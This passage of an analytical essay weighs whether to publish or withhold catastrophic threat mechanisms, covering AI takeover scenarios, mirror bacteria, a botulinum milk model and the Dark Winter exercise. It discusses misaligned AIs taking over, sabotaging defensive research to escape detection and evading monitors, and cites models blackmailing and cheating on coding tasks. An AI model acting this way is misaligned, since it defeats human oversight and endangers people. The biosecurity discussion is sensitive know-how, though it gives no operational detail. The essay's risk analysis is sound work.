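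Buterin estimates that the three protections together would reduce transmission by perhaps 10 to 20 times, and says this would stop even measles. Common estimates of the reproduction number for measles run from 12 to 18. An 18-fold reduction would bring it down to one or less, but a 10-fold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and measles would still spread. The combined estimate also assumes that nearly everyone gets all three protections. Buterin describes the figures as far from the theoretical limit, and more advanced technology might do much better.

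The attack in *AI 2027* depends on infecting almost everyone quietly before killing them. Buterin thinks devices that continuously read the genetic material in the environment would catch the virus, even if nobody had seen its sequence before. He says a full biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, and that these defenses would not stop mirror life or mosquito-sized drones. But a high chance that the attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose.

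None of this helps if the leading AI runs everyone's security, can hack the defences, or has convinced people they don't need them. Buterin therefore goes on to discuss computer attacks and persuasion.

Buterin expects an attacker with a superhuman bug-finder to find plenty of bugs in the short term. In the long term, he argues, developers can run the same kind of program on their own code before releasing it, which favours defence. He supports this with thin evidence, a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code from a survey he had an AI model compile. His better argument is that a hundred million superintelligent copies, thinking at 2,400 times human speed, ought to be able to write secure code for the systems that keep people alive. If they can't, they are much less powerful than the scenario requires. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 don't settle the question, because his claim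 is about the long term.

He wants people to defend themselves against a superhuman persuader with a slightly less capable AI of their own, running locally and loyal to them. In a short timeline, it might be enough to protect the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions. He offers small precedents, such as a Taiwanese app that checks messages for rumours and suspicious links. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were largely unable to tell when an AI's claims were inaccurate, which suggests such a helper might be useful, but they didn't test one.

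### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy, including bioweapons, and that a friendly rival AI could prepare quickly enough. But he objected that this ending has no such rival. The leading companies' AIs are all misaligned, and by 2028 they have absorbed or crushed their competitors. The same problem applies to Buterin's loyal helper, because nobody outside those companies could build a good enough one.

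The commenter abramdemski generalized the objection, arguing that AIs would develop all of the defensive technology and that the best AIs would be working together. If one invention would prevent a takeover, those AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

Tom Davidson, another commenter, asked whether they could do that without being caught. He suggested that the company's employees, who don't want to die, could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo compared the employees to the public today, who may distrust an AI company but cannot agree on what it should be doing instead. An AI could spend heavily on defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would work. Lukas Finnveden, a third commenter, replied that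 a whole company has far more influence over its AI than a few activists have over a company. Kokotajlo conceded the point, explaining that he had been imagining a company whose leaders already trusted the AI.

Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be messier than the story. He thought Buterin's defences might prevent a single clean strike without preventing defeat. France, for example, might protect its power grid from a superintelligent hacker and still face an enormous robot army built by the American and Chinese economies.

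Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, including who builds the defences and when, and predicted that Buterin would run into trouble. The request is reasonable because a defence plan can leave out awkward steps as easily as an attack plan can.

Buterin and Kokotajlo agree that the size of the leader's advantage matters. Buterin writes that defence is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets far ahead. Kokotajlo says he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one of them had an aligned AI, which he thinks unlikely. Davidson considers even a six-month gap acceptable, because he thinks a takeover and building defences would both take years. By early 2026 the AI Futures Project was writing about rivals only a month behind the leader. A gap that small would satisfy Kokotajlo's first condition,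 but not his condition that one of the companies has an aligned AI.

### "It was only an example"

In both debates, some defenders said the mechanism had never mattered much. One commenter wrote that *AI 2027* uses a biological attack because it is easy to imagine, and that naming the likely method would require thinking like a superintelligence.

A commenter on another forum thread imagined a woman named Alice who keeps saying that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are fine, Alice says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The commenter argued that Alice may still be right, but that her listeners should believe her a little less.

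A defender replied that the real warning had been about a saboteur on board, and that the boilers were just one thing the saboteur might try. The defender said that if he had put the chance of sinking at 56.4 per cent before hearing from the engineer, he would not change it afterwards. The first commenter answered that if people picked the ten most promising ways to sink the ship and all ten proved impossible, everyone would surely lower their estimate, so one failure should lower it slightly.

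The first commenter is right about the direction, and a little arithmetic shows why. Take five independent routes to catastrophe, each with an invented 5 per cent chance of working, which makes a 22.6 per cent chance that at least one works. If someone proved that one particular route worked, the total would rise to 100 per cent. If someone proved that it didn't, four routes would remain and the total would fall to 18.5 per cent. The original estimate is the weighted average of the two:

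(5% × 100%) + (95% × 18.5%) = 22.6%

An author who would count a working route as evidence for the estimate must therefore count a failed route as at least weak evidence against it.

The defender may still be right that the change is small, as it is whenever there are many minor routes. How much a criticism matters depends largely on whether the critic has found a fault in one route or an obstacle that affects the others too. Suppose that the reason the first route fails also halves the chances of the remaining four:

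| Result of the criticism | Routes left | Chance of each | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| No criticism yet | 5 | 5% | 22.6% |
| One route fails for its own reasons | 4 | 5% | 18.5% |
| One route fails, and the same obstacle halves the others | 4 | 2.5% | 9.6% |

In the last row, the total falls by more than half, although the critic has refuted only one route. It can therefore be worth criticising a mechanism that authors chose partly because it was safe to print, since its failure may be evidence about the mechanisms they didn't print.

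Much of what Moriarty told titotal belongs in the middle row. The difficulty of repairing a microscope tip on diamond wouldn't stop an AI from spreading a virus or building robots. Titotal's point about experiments, if right, belongs in the last row, because an AI that has to wait for deliveries, samples and failed tests will be slower at almost any attack that needs new technology. Buterin's rival AI would be an obstacle to nearly every route, which is probably why his critics spent so much time on whether it would exist. If they are right that the AIs would control the defences, every route is more likely to succeed.

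A mechanism presented as a lower bound should matter more than one presented as an example. The argument is that the method would work, so a very capable AI could do at least this well. If the method doesn't work, it sets no lower bound. A superintelligence might still find something better, but that claim then rests on a general belief about what intelligence can achieve, not on the nanotechnology. Yudkowsky chose his example because others had analysed the physics in detail, so a problem with the physics is a fair objection.

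Replacing a failed mechanism is also reasonable if the new one gets its own estimate. Engineered bacteria may be easier to make than diamond machines, but it isn't clear that they would provide the computers and power stations an AI needs once people are gone. Commenters also doubted that bacteria could strike everywhere at once. Someone who switches from one mechanism to the other needs new arguments to keep claiming the speed and certainty of the original story.

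The reply "It would think of something better" may be true, but it gives a critic no steps to examine. It protects a claim from any test when the author keeps the same estimate however many routes fail, and always replaces them with something nobody has described. It helps if authors say in advance what would change their minds. Kokotajlo came close when he named a three-month gap and an aligned competitor, since people can observe how far apart the companies are.

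### The charge of unfalsifiability

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a broader accusation against Yudkowsky and Soares. The three co-founded the AI company Mechanize and open by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world, so they are hardly neutral. They mostly criticize the book's theory of what AIs will want and say little about how an AI would attack.

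Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes predictions about today's systems, not for proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. They call a theory that only makes predictions about future superintelligences "functionally unfalsifiable". They point out that millions of people use AI models every day, in situations the training never covered, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies train models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could dismiss anyone's good behaviour this way. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

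The book's online supplement does offer evidence, including blackmail by Claude, cheating on coding tasks, and a period when the chatbot Grok was extremely antisemitic. Barnett and colleagues say that this behaviour looks human, whereas the theory predicts alien motives. They suspect that the theory can fit any outcome, because it always explains new evidence afterwards and never predicts it.

Some replies under a repost of the essay make good points. One is that a logical argument can be evidence. If a person can work out a strategy by which an AI would behave well during training and badly later, that is a reason to worry about more capable models, even if current ones can't carry it out. Some dangerous behaviour may also appear only once a system is capable enough to succeed at it, in which case its absence now is less reassuring than it sounds.

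Another reply is that critics should attack the best version of the case, in which an AI doesn't need alien motives to be dangerous. A human with ordinary selfish motives and superhuman abilities would be alarming enough. This answers the point about human-like misbehaviour quite well, although another commenter objected that without alien motives the argument is no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's.

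A cleverer defence, from another discussion, is that a view is falsifiable only relative to a rival view. Suppose people are arguing about whether a fire will kill a dog. Those who expect the dog to die can make different predictions from people who think the fire will go out. But they can't do this with someone who expects the fire to grow and the dog to survive somehow, because both expect to see the same things until the end. The optimist's view is then just as hard to test in advance. Critics reply that a theory is normally called falsifiable if it rules something out, and "the sky may or may not be green" rules out nothing, whatever anyone else believes.

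The fire example is helpful, but it is a poor defence of great confidence. If two theories predict the same observations until the last moment, those observations can't justify near-certainty in either. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. An estimate of 10 per cent can rest on uncertainty, but one of 99.5 per cent requires a theory good enough to rule out most of the ways things might go well. A forum critic asked why a model that strong hadn't produced more successful predictions along the way. Yudkowsky's answer is that endpoints are easier to predict than the path to them. That is sometimes true, as when a novice plays a grandmaster, but we can predict that result because we have seen many earlier games, and we have no similar record for AI catastrophe.

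Barnett and colleagues think the most plausible AI risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems. By that standard, the 2026 break-ins have strengthened the case for worrying about at least one early step in the takeover stories. One strength of the standard is that new evidence can support either side.

Kraus shows that a critic can examine a story in detail even if it isn't a testable theory. He treats each obstacle that Sable overcomes as a place where people could stop it. Its developers could treat it as a warning when Sable begins thinking in a language they can't read. The company could better guard the parameters that Sable steals, laboratories could tighten their security, and other models could monitor Sable's messages. Kraus also finds some background assumptions implausible, such as that a company would do no real safety testing before releasing an AI able to solve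 the most famous problem in mathematics.

These objections apply to many routes, since almost any takeover needs an AI that escapes notice. They don't show that people would take the precautions. Yudkowsky argued in reply to Kokotajlo's post that people tend not to, and that governments didn't invest heavily in fast pandemic defences even after Covid.

### What the critics could not test

*AGI Ruin* contains no design for the machines it describes. Titotal had to use the published research on diamond instead, so defenders could say he had refuted a different technology. If Yudkowsky had published a design, titotal could have looked for the step that fails. But there may be no design to publish, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have one.

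Buterin knew more about how the pathogens were released than about what they were. He knew that there were a dozen, that the AI released them in major cities and that a chemical spray triggered them later. He could use this to argue about air filters and detection, but he couldn't check whether the pathogens would mostly travel through the air, how many people each case would infect, or whether his sensors would recognise them. Defenders of the scenario couldn't show that the filters would fail either. Buterin's approach partly avoids this problem because cleaner air helps against a wide range of diseases, as Bakerlee and Alexanian also point out, but that doesn't establish whether a particular pathogen design would be an exception.

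He had even less to test on computer attacks and persuasion. *AI 2027* includes no specific software flaw that an engineer could look for and no conversation that a psychologist could try on volunteers, so he could only argue about whether attackers or defenders generally have the advantage.

The clearest case of someone openly withholding a mechanism in these two debates is the commenter who made the claim about engineered bacteria. The commenter made it just as the published mechanism was starting to look doubtful. titotal had written a long post checking the chemistry of diamond, but couldn't check this claim in the same way because the commenter withheld the mechanism.

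## Threats that were first withheld or contested and then published

Withheld mechanisms sometimes come out later, and outsiders can then check what they previously had to take on trust. In the clearest recent case, which also involves a bacterium, a group of scientists discussed privately during 2024 whether a mirror bacterium could cause a global catastrophe. That December, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) set out their reasoning in *Science*, alongside a 299-page technical report.

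### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. The sugars in DNA are right-handed, and the amino acids in proteins are left-handed. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules the other way round. Nobody has made one, and most specialists think it would take another 10 to 30 years.

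Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. James Smith, who co-wrote the *Science* article, told 80,000 Hours that immune sensors are like right-handed gloves, which would fit a mirror bacterium as poorly as they fit a left hand. The viruses and amoebae that normally kill bacteria would have similar trouble with it. The organism might therefore infect people, animals and plants, and live in soil and water.

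Smith's first question was what a mirror organism would eat, since most of the food around it would have the wrong handedness. He and his colleagues answer that some nutrients have no left or right form, and that enough of these exist for slow growth.

A slow-growing organism can still spread if hardly anything kills it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary bacterium grows by 10 per cent an hour and loses 10 per cent an hour to its enemies, so its population stays level. A mirror bacterium that grows by only 2 per cent an hour but loses 0.5 per cent gains 1.5 per cent an hour, and its population doubles about every two days. Much of the scientific dispute is about whether losses would fall further than growth.

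### A public idea and a private analysis

The idea of mirror microbes was never secret. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* traces the first warning to 1992, when scientists writing in *Science* said such organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life". *Wired* discussed them in 2010.

These warnings had little effect. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million (Congressional Research Service, 2025) for work to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". On this reference's three-level scale, people had named the threat for decades, but nobody had outlined it well enough for the researchers working towards mirror cells to take it seriously.

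In the same year, the foundation Open Philanthropy began funding MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt's research on biosecurity, including mirror life. Accounts differ on who first raised the worry about mirror life. Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, credits someone in the foundation's biosecurity group. Zimmer (2024), who covered the story for the *New York Times*, writes that Esvelt had vaguely wondered about the danger before, and raised it with the foundation once mirror cells began to look feasible.

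Open Philanthropy then brought together immunologists, ecologists, plant biologists and researchers who were trying to make mirror cells. They spent weeks searching the scientific literature for a reason the danger wasn't real. Vaughn Cooper, an evolutionary biologist in the group, told Zimmer that they had all done their best to refute the idea and had failed. Kate Adamala, who had shared in the 2019 grants, and some of her colleagues stopped working on mirror cells.

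In *The Doomsday Organism*, Zadeh describes an online meeting of a biology security committee a few weeks before the danger became public. John Glass, a leading synthetic biologist, explained the danger to members on condition that they kept it to themselves.

The private stage worked fairly well compared with the private circles that people in biosecurity complain about. It included people from several disciplines, and some of its members stood to benefit professionally if the worry turned out to be wrong. But in the autumn of 2024, an outsider would have known only that some eminent people were alarmed.

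### Why the scientists published

In a section of the technical report explaining the decision, the scientists write that drawing attention to a threat is not always the best way to deal with it, and they give two reasons for drawing attention to this one.

One reason for publishing the warning about mirror bacteria was that the people most likely to build them were well-meaning. Without a warning, ordinary research would probably produce mirror bacteria eventually, and an accident could do irreversible harm. Scientists and funders had to know about the danger to avoid it, and there were too many of them in the field to tell them all in confidence.

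The other reason is that malicious people could do little with the information for now. The scientists thought that success within a decade would need an effort like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled people, a large budget and free access to specialised supplies. If legitimate laboratories and suppliers knew what to avoid, they could keep the task that hard. Smith has since put the cost at $500 million to $1 billion.

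The usual argument about uplift supported publication in this case. Publication gave would-be attackers very little they could use soon, and it gave most of the people who might otherwise have built the organism a reason to stop. The same argument would probably not support publishing a method that a small group could use next year and that no respectable laboratory was working on.

The second reason also depends on how long the task stays hard. George Church, a Harvard geneticist and one of the scientists behind the warning, has said that someone "sufficiently mischievous" could already make a start from published work. Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) reports that he has cited recent advances, including an artificial cell announced in July 2026 that can feed, grow and copy itself. If Church is right about the pace, the scientists had less time than they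 thought. That strengthens the case for warning builders early, but the published analysis could also become useful to an attacker sooner.

### What outsiders made of it

Critics could now say which step they doubted. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, argued in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and wouldn't survive well. He later told Zadeh that supporters of a moratorium had not taken competition for food seriously enough.

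Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports modelling that supports him, suggesting that natural microbes would outcompete mirror ones in the wild. If this holds up, it weakens the part of the warning about oceans and soils. It probably matters less for infection, because a bacterium that the immune system doesn't detect has few competitors in a person's blood.

It is also uncertain whether mirror bacteria could infect a host. The British government's scientific advisers noted that mirror molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity but could also stop it from using some of the normal ways into a host's cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report. Settling this by direct experiment would require making a mirror bacterium, which everyone wants to avoid. Researchers can more safely test the reverse by putting ordinary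 bacteria in surroundings made of mirror molecules, and Smith would like to see more of these tests.

Other critics accept that there may be a danger but object to the priority it gets. Alexander Titus, a member of a US commission on biotechnology, told Zadeh that a doomsday scenario distracts from measurable biological threats. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biologist, has spent a decade working towards a mirror version of the cell's protein-making machinery, which might help make drugs. He has warned against hasty bans. Glass thinks that completing this machinery would bring mirror life much closer.

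None of these people has refuted the warning. Sebastian Oehm, another scientist behind it, told Zadeh that the group had hoped outsiders would find an error, but none had. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist at King's College London who had no part in the project, agreed that nobody should create mirror organisms. Still, readers can now see that the argument depends on food supply, predation and immunity, and can follow the dispute about each. Titotal had no such list of steps to examine for the engineered bacteria.

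A commenter under a forum post about the *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* argued that secrecy in biosecurity had made it hard for outsiders to tell how serious the risks were. The commenter suggested that one terrible example that people could discuss might therefore help even those who are more worried about a threat they can't mention. Someone replied that the field already had public examples, such as the arguments over making viruses more dangerous in the laboratory.

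A public example can mislead readers who treat it as typical, though. Mirror life is unusual because it has few foreseeable benefits, no strong commercial backers and a long lead time.

### How institutions responded

Official bodies have mostly agreed with the warning. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on mirror cells. According to Smith, the British government concluded that creating mirror life should be prevented, and a German expert committee endorsed the analysis of the risks. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for clear red lines and better monitoring.

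In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) urge American policymakers to start on laws and treaties now because these take a long time. Scientists and regulators met in Singapore in September 2026 to discuss what the limits should be. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* argues for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA while still allowing useful mirror molecules.

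Some of this agreement is less independent than it looks. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also supports the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which Smith directs. The Fund asked the US National Academies to hold their workshop. The workshop therefore doesn't quite count as a check by people with no tie to the original authors, though that doesn't make its findings wrong.

No harm from the publication is publicly known. According to BBC Science Focus, no research group is known to be trying to create a mirror organism. But this is weak evidence that publication was safe, because less than two years have passed and the scientists expected creating one to take at least a decade.

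The attention hazard may have been smaller than people feared, because the public hardly noticed. Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist who had heard Glass's private briefing, told Zadeh that she had expected an outcry and there wasn't one. At a large synthetic biology event in Paris in October 2025, most of the audience at a session on mirror life had heard little or nothing about it. This is a mixed result, because the warning was meant to reach young synthetic biologists, among others.

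Mirror life appeared in *AI 2027* within about four months of the threat's publication, and Amodei later explained at some length why it might spread. This is consistent with writers on AI choosing mechanisms that others have already made public, although a new and frightening threat might have attracted them anyway.

### Could an AI have worked it out?

Esvelt knew of a catastrophic threat whose full analysis was not yet in any model's training data, so he used the period before publication to test whether a model would discover it. He reported the results in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

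Esvelt recruited twelve people with graduate training in biology who didn't know about the coming report. They had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released a mirror version of a common bacterium. Ten could use the web and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, and the other two could use only the web. Esvelt then questioned Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 himself, trying not to give away the answers. Copies of Sonnet graded all the responses against the unpublished report.

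| Who asked the questions | Help available | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten biologists unaware of the danger | Sonnet and the web | 28.5 |
| Two biologists unaware of the danger | The web only | 43.5 |
| Esvelt | Sonnet | 80 |
| Esvelt | Haiku | 5 |

The biologists who used Sonnet scored no higher than the 2010 *Wired* article, which scored 36 on the same scale. Sonnet's claim that a mirror bacterium would starve often misled them. Esvelt got past this by asking for examples and telling the model to reconsider its claims whether or not they were right. Haiku's answers maintained that the organism couldn't survive anywhere.

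Esvelt suggests that models may go through four stages. At first a model can't reason about a threat at all. Later it can do so with an expert who already knows the threat, then with an expert who doesn't, and finally with someone unskilled. He puts Haiku in the first stage and Sonnet in the second.

The study is too small to establish this. It covers one threat, and in its comparison of people with and without the model, one group had only two people. The largest difference depends on questioning by Esvelt alone, who knew the answers and admits that he can't be sure he kept hints out of his questions or gave both models equal help. Sonnet also graded its own work. Even so, a 75-point gap between two models would be hard to explain by uneven prompting alone, and Esvelt's result with Sonnet at least shows that the model could put the argument together when someone guided it.

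If later models can do this for people who don't know what they are looking for, withholding an idea will keep it secret for less time. In Bakerlee and Alexanian's 30-year example, publishing a weapon design ten years before it would have become known anyway lengthened the world's exposure by half. If AI models would reveal the same design after three years, publishing it today would lengthen the exposure from 27 years to 30, an increase of 11 per cent. Defenders would also have three years' warning instead of ten, which makes it more urgent to tell them.

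Someone who knows that a threat exists still has much to do before they can carry it out. Smith thinks AI may help less with making mirror bacteria than with other biological threats, because most of the remaining work is trial and error in a laboratory.

The results also suggest that vague warnings could become riskier. Esvelt had a large advantage over the twelve biologists because he knew there was something to find. An author who names a mechanism without explaining it gives readers some of that advantage, and a reader with a capable model may be able to fill in more of the rest. This inference rests on one person's success with one model, but it applies directly to scenarios that name a weapon and give no further detail.

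Researchers can't properly repeat the mirror life test on newer models, because the models' training data probably includes the report. Another test would need a different threat that is still secret. Esvelt proposes that biologists with concerns they haven't made public help developers check new models under secure conditions, which would require some form of restricted review.

### The milk paper

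A similar argument about publication had taken place in the newspapers twenty years earlier. Lawrence Wein, a management scientist at Stanford, and his graduate student Yifan Liu built a mathematical model of a terrorist attack on the US milk supply with botulinum toxin. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) accepted their paper in 2005.

Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the US Department of Health and Human Services, asked the National Academy of Sciences not to publish the paper. Progressive Grocer's *Despite NAS Concerns, Nation's Got Safe Milk, Says Industry* quotes his letter, which called the paper a "road map for terrorists". According to HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism*, he also objected that his department, rather than the academy, would have to deal with any dire consequences.

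The journal waited four weeks and then printed the paper "as originally accepted", as The Scientist reported. In the meantime, Wein had described the attack in the *New York Times* and put the toll in the hundreds of thousands. For about a month, anyone could read the conclusion, but only people with advance copies, such as journalists, could see the model behind it. Such a delay does little to stop a terrorist from getting the idea, and it makes the claim harder to check.

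The academy's president defended the decision in an editorial, *Modeling attacks on the food supply* (Alberts, 2005). The Los Angeles Times' *Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill* reported his argument that a terrorist would learn nothing useful from the paper about how much toxin to use. Safer pasteurisation was voluntary, and he thought alerting the public and state governments would help federal officials get every dairy to adopt it. Wein put the cost of removing the threat at one cent per half-gallon of milk, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005).

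Some of the sharpest critics thought the paper was too weak to be a road map. Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist at the University of Maryland, and George Smith of GlobalSecurity.org wrote a rejoinder, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online. They looked up the three sources Wein and Liu cited for the assumption that terrorists could make enough toxin: a 1971 journal article mainly about a different protein, a short newspaper interview with an Iraqi scientist, and a discussion paper by a former US official. In their view, none showed that terrorists could do it.

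Leitenberg and his co-author also pointed out that three of the model's basic assumptions were each uncertain by a factor of a thousand or more, as Wein himself recognised. If all three were wrong by that much in the same direction, the result would be too high by a factor of:

1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000,000

The estimated toll would fall from hundreds of thousands of people to less than one. It is unlikely that all three errors are that large and point the same way, so this is an extreme case, not a better estimate. But it shows how little confidence the original number deserved, and the critics could work this out only because Wein and Liu had stated their assumptions.

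The dispute also revealed that Wein had not accounted for a change that dairies had quietly made to their pasteurisation about a year earlier, which would destroy much more of the toxin. Wein and Alberts both accepted that changes since 2001 might mean the estimate should be lower. The mistake came partly from secrecy among defenders, because Leitenberg and his co-author cite an internal document for the change, and Wein, a modeller at Stanford, had no obvious way of seeing it.

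The *New York Times* turned down the reply because it did not publish rebuttals on its opinion page, so people who read the claim did not necessarily see the response to it. At a later workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*, a dairy industry representative was still voicing concerns about the disclosure. No attack of this kind on the milk supply is publicly known in the two decades since.

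### Dark Winter

In June 2001 several American research institutes ran an exercise called Dark Winter, in which former senior officials played the members of the National Security Council during a smallpox attack. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. The country did not have enough vaccine for the outbreak, and the exercise ended with the disease still spreading.

The result depended heavily on the assumption that each infected person would infect ten others. Tara O'Toole, Michael Mair and Thomas Inglesby, who helped design the exercise, defended this assumption in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002) with evidence from past outbreaks in Europe. Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated a lower figure of 3.5 to 6 for a modern population in *Nature* in December 2001, and a team at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used 3 in its model.

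If nobody intervenes, one case leads to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection when each case infects ten people, but only 27 when each infects three. A country might contain the smaller outbreak with vaccine it already had.

The designers revealed nothing dangerous by stating the number, since the history of smallpox is in the medical literature. Critics did not need to know how the attackers had obtained or released the virus. A writer could likewise withhold the origin of a fictional pathogen and still publish how fast it spreads and how many people it kills. Buterin could have judged his air filters against *AI 2027* much more easily if he had known how fast its pathogen spreads.

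### The cases nobody can examine

These three examples are very little evidence that publishing a threat usually helps people understand it without causing harm. None of the publications is known to have caused harm, but even if each had carried a 30 per cent chance of leading to an attack, the chance that none of them did would be 0.7³, or about 34 per cent.

The cases are also far from a random sample. The mirror life scientists published because they thought an attacker could do little with the information, and Alberts made much the same argument about milk. If people with information more useful to an attacker kept it private, the threats they knew about can't appear here, though those would have been the most dangerous to publish. Threats that specialists examined in private and found to be imaginary are missing too, which may make withheld threats seem more credible than they are.

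All three cases are biological, so they provide little evidence about whether it is safe to publish a way for an AI to deceive its developers or take over a computer network. Harm from publication is also hard to trace. The evidence that Western warnings caught al-Zawahiri's attention became public only because a looter in Kabul happened to sell the computer that held it.

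## How far to trust risk estimates that rest on undisclosed mechanisms

Few withheld mechanisms become as fully public as mirror life did. Usually outsiders hear only that informed people know of attack routes they cannot publish, and have to decide how much that should change their risk estimate. The claim is some evidence, since these people do sometimes know things that others don't. But if outsiders accepted it without question, anyone could make a danger seem greater by hinting at a secret.

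### What one claim is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. For a claim like this, the size of the revision depends on how much more often an expert would make the claim if the route were sound than if it were not.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider gives a route a 20 per cent chance of being sound, which is odds of 1 to 4. An expert who has looked into it would say that it works 60 per cent of the time if it is sound, and 30 per cent of the time if it isn't. The claim is then twice as likely if the route is sound, so it doubles the odds:

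1/4 × 2 = 1/2, or odds of 1 to 2, which is a probability of 33%

If five experts reach the same view independently, each of them doubles the odds:

1/4 × 2⁵ = 8, or odds of 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89%

But if four of the five are repeating what the first told them, the outsider has heard only one independent report, and the estimate should stay near 33 per cent.

Outsiders rarely know which of these has happened, and even a slight suspicion matters a great deal. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all five got the claim from one source. Together, their reports multiply the odds by:

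(0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6⁵) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3⁵) = 4.0

That gives 50 per cent instead of 89. Five experts working independently would all make the same mistake only about 0.2 per cent of the time (0.3⁵), while five who rely on one source would all be wrong 30 per cent of the time. If the route is unsound, their agreement almost certainly came from a shared source.

| What the outsider has heard | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the route is sound |
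|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 20% |
| One claim | 2 | 33% |
| Five claims from one source | 2 | 33% |
| Five claims, 50% chance of one source | 2.2 | 36% |
| Five claims, 10% chance of one source | 4.0 | 50% |
| Five independent claims | 32 | 89% |
| Five independent claims and five independent denials | 1.9 | 33% |

Five independent claims that an attack route would work should count for much less if five other experts examined the route and thought it would fail. Outsiders may never hear from the experts who doubted it, because the information hazard norm discourages people from discussing a route even to say that it wouldn't work.

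The five experts might also have five different routes in mind. Each route would then have a 33 per cent chance of being sound, and the chance that at least one was sound would be about 87 per cent. This is similar to the result for five independent reports on one route, but the outsider would have started at 67 per cent, the chance that at least one of five routes is sound when each has a 20 per cent chance.

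The factor of two is the hardest number to judge. It would be much larger if experts seldom believed in routes that don't work. But nobody can safely test most of these routes, and specialists can be sincerely wrong, like the researchers who kept the sequence of a supposedly untreatable toxin private. The factor should be smaller for a vague claim such as "there are ways to do it", which is easier to make by mistake than a claim about one method that colleagues could contradict.

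A workable attack route causes harm only if somebody uses it. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a capable group will try this one, a single expert's claim raises the estimated risk from 1 per cent to about 1.7 per cent.

### Communities that share their experts

In a small field, people often learn about threats from the same few colleagues. Some people who work on biosecurity within effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, have complained about this. Senior people disagree about what is safe to discuss, and can't always explain their judgement without revealing the information, so junior people tend to defer to them without fully understanding why. By one insider's account, a single foundation, Open Philanthropy, controlled all the community-building efforts, and its staff had too little time to explain their thinking in person. Another researcher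 said that some newcomers accepted a short list of approved projects without question, and had asked whether the researcher would work on protective equipment or ultraviolet light.

The newcomers may be right to defer to the senior people, who probably know more. But an outsider who hears the same warning from ten newcomers learns hardly more than from hearing it once.

This becomes a practical problem when advocates ask for money. Protective hoods with powered air filters cost at least $500 each, so a stockpile for 1 per cent of the world's population would cost about $40 billion and last around five years. A government would reasonably want to know which pathogens justify that expense. If advocates can't say, it may suspect that they have no good answer. One professor who was sympathetic to the movement could not see how its biosecurity people expected to solve a problem they could not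 discuss.

A grantmaker in the field replied that information hazards were only one cause of the secrecy. Organisations also publish little because writing takes time and because they worry about public relations and their relationships with donors. The grantmaker thought these obstacles would generally be easier to overcome than information hazards. Some of what outsiders take for dangerous secrets may therefore just be reasoning that nobody has written up.

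### What critics find in the public case

Published research can have the same problem of shared sources. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviews four studies of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. The first gave chatbots to small groups of students but had no comparison group using only the internet. Studies by RAND, with 45 people, and OpenAI, with 100, found no statistically significant benefit from the chatbot. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 models without fully explaining its methods.

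The contractor Gryphon Scientific was involved in all of these studies except the first. A flaw in its approach could have affected all three of those studies, so they shouldn't be counted as three independent results. This shared involvement weakens the reassuring findings as much as Anthropic's mildly worrying one.

Peppin and colleagues mainly object that the threat models are incomplete. An attacker needs an idea, materials, laboratory skills and a way to release the result. The studies measured how much AI helped with finding information and planning, and they knew of no experiment that connected this help to the later steps. For AI tools built for biology, they also found little research on how a design on a computer would lead to actual harm. They recommend analysing the whole chain from idea to release.

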